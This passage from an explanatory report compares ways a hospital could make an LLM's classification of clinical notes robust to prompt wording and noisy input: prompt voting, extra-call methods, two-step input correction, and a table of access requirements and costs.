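The hospital could instead send each note with several prompts and combine the answers. Sadrieh's review cites *Ask Me Anything*, a 2022 method that combines imperfect prompts this way and can beat a single hand-tuned one. In the earlier ten-note example, F1, F2 and F3 get seven, six and eight notes right. A majority vote gets eight right, above their average of seven, because most of their mistakes fall on different notes. But F alone gets nine right, and voting can't fix note 10, because every wording gets it wrong. Voting also triples the number of calls for as long as the system is in use.

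Other ways of using extra model calls may not help. Fu and Barez tested generating four drafts and having the model choose one, rewriting the request first, and passing drafts between several copies of the model. None of these methods beat ordinary fine-tuning on average quality for Llama 3 8B, although choosing among drafts gave the best average on Llama 2 13B. None combined answers to several fixed prompts, so the results are only indirect evidence about voting.

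If the main problem is noisy notes, a separate prompt can correct the text before the model answers. *Robustness of Prompting* (Mu, Chu and colleagues, 2025) tested this two-step method on arithmetic questions. Character errors lowered average accuracy from 84.3% to 77.5%, and correcting the questions first raised it to 82.2%. Adding irrelevant details instead lowered accuracy to 58.9%, and the two-step method raised it to 74.0%. A prompt from the optimiser PromptAgent scored only 52.0% on questions with irrelevant details, so optimising the prompt had not protected it from noise. The paper used the same five kinds of noise to develop and test the corrections, so the method may do less well on others. In a hospital, the correction step could also delete a clinical detail that only looks irrelevant.

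Access to the model limits which of these methods the hospital can use:

| Method | Possible with only text access through an API? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Adding stability to a prompt search | Yes | Extra calls during the search |
| Voting over several prompts | Yes | One call per prompt for every note |
| Correcting the input first | Yes | An extra call for every note |
| Fine-tuning on many wordings, as in PAFT | Only if the provider offers fine-tuning | Training, repeated for each new model |
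| LAP or Prompt-TIES | No, they need the weights and control of the training process | Training hardware and expertise |
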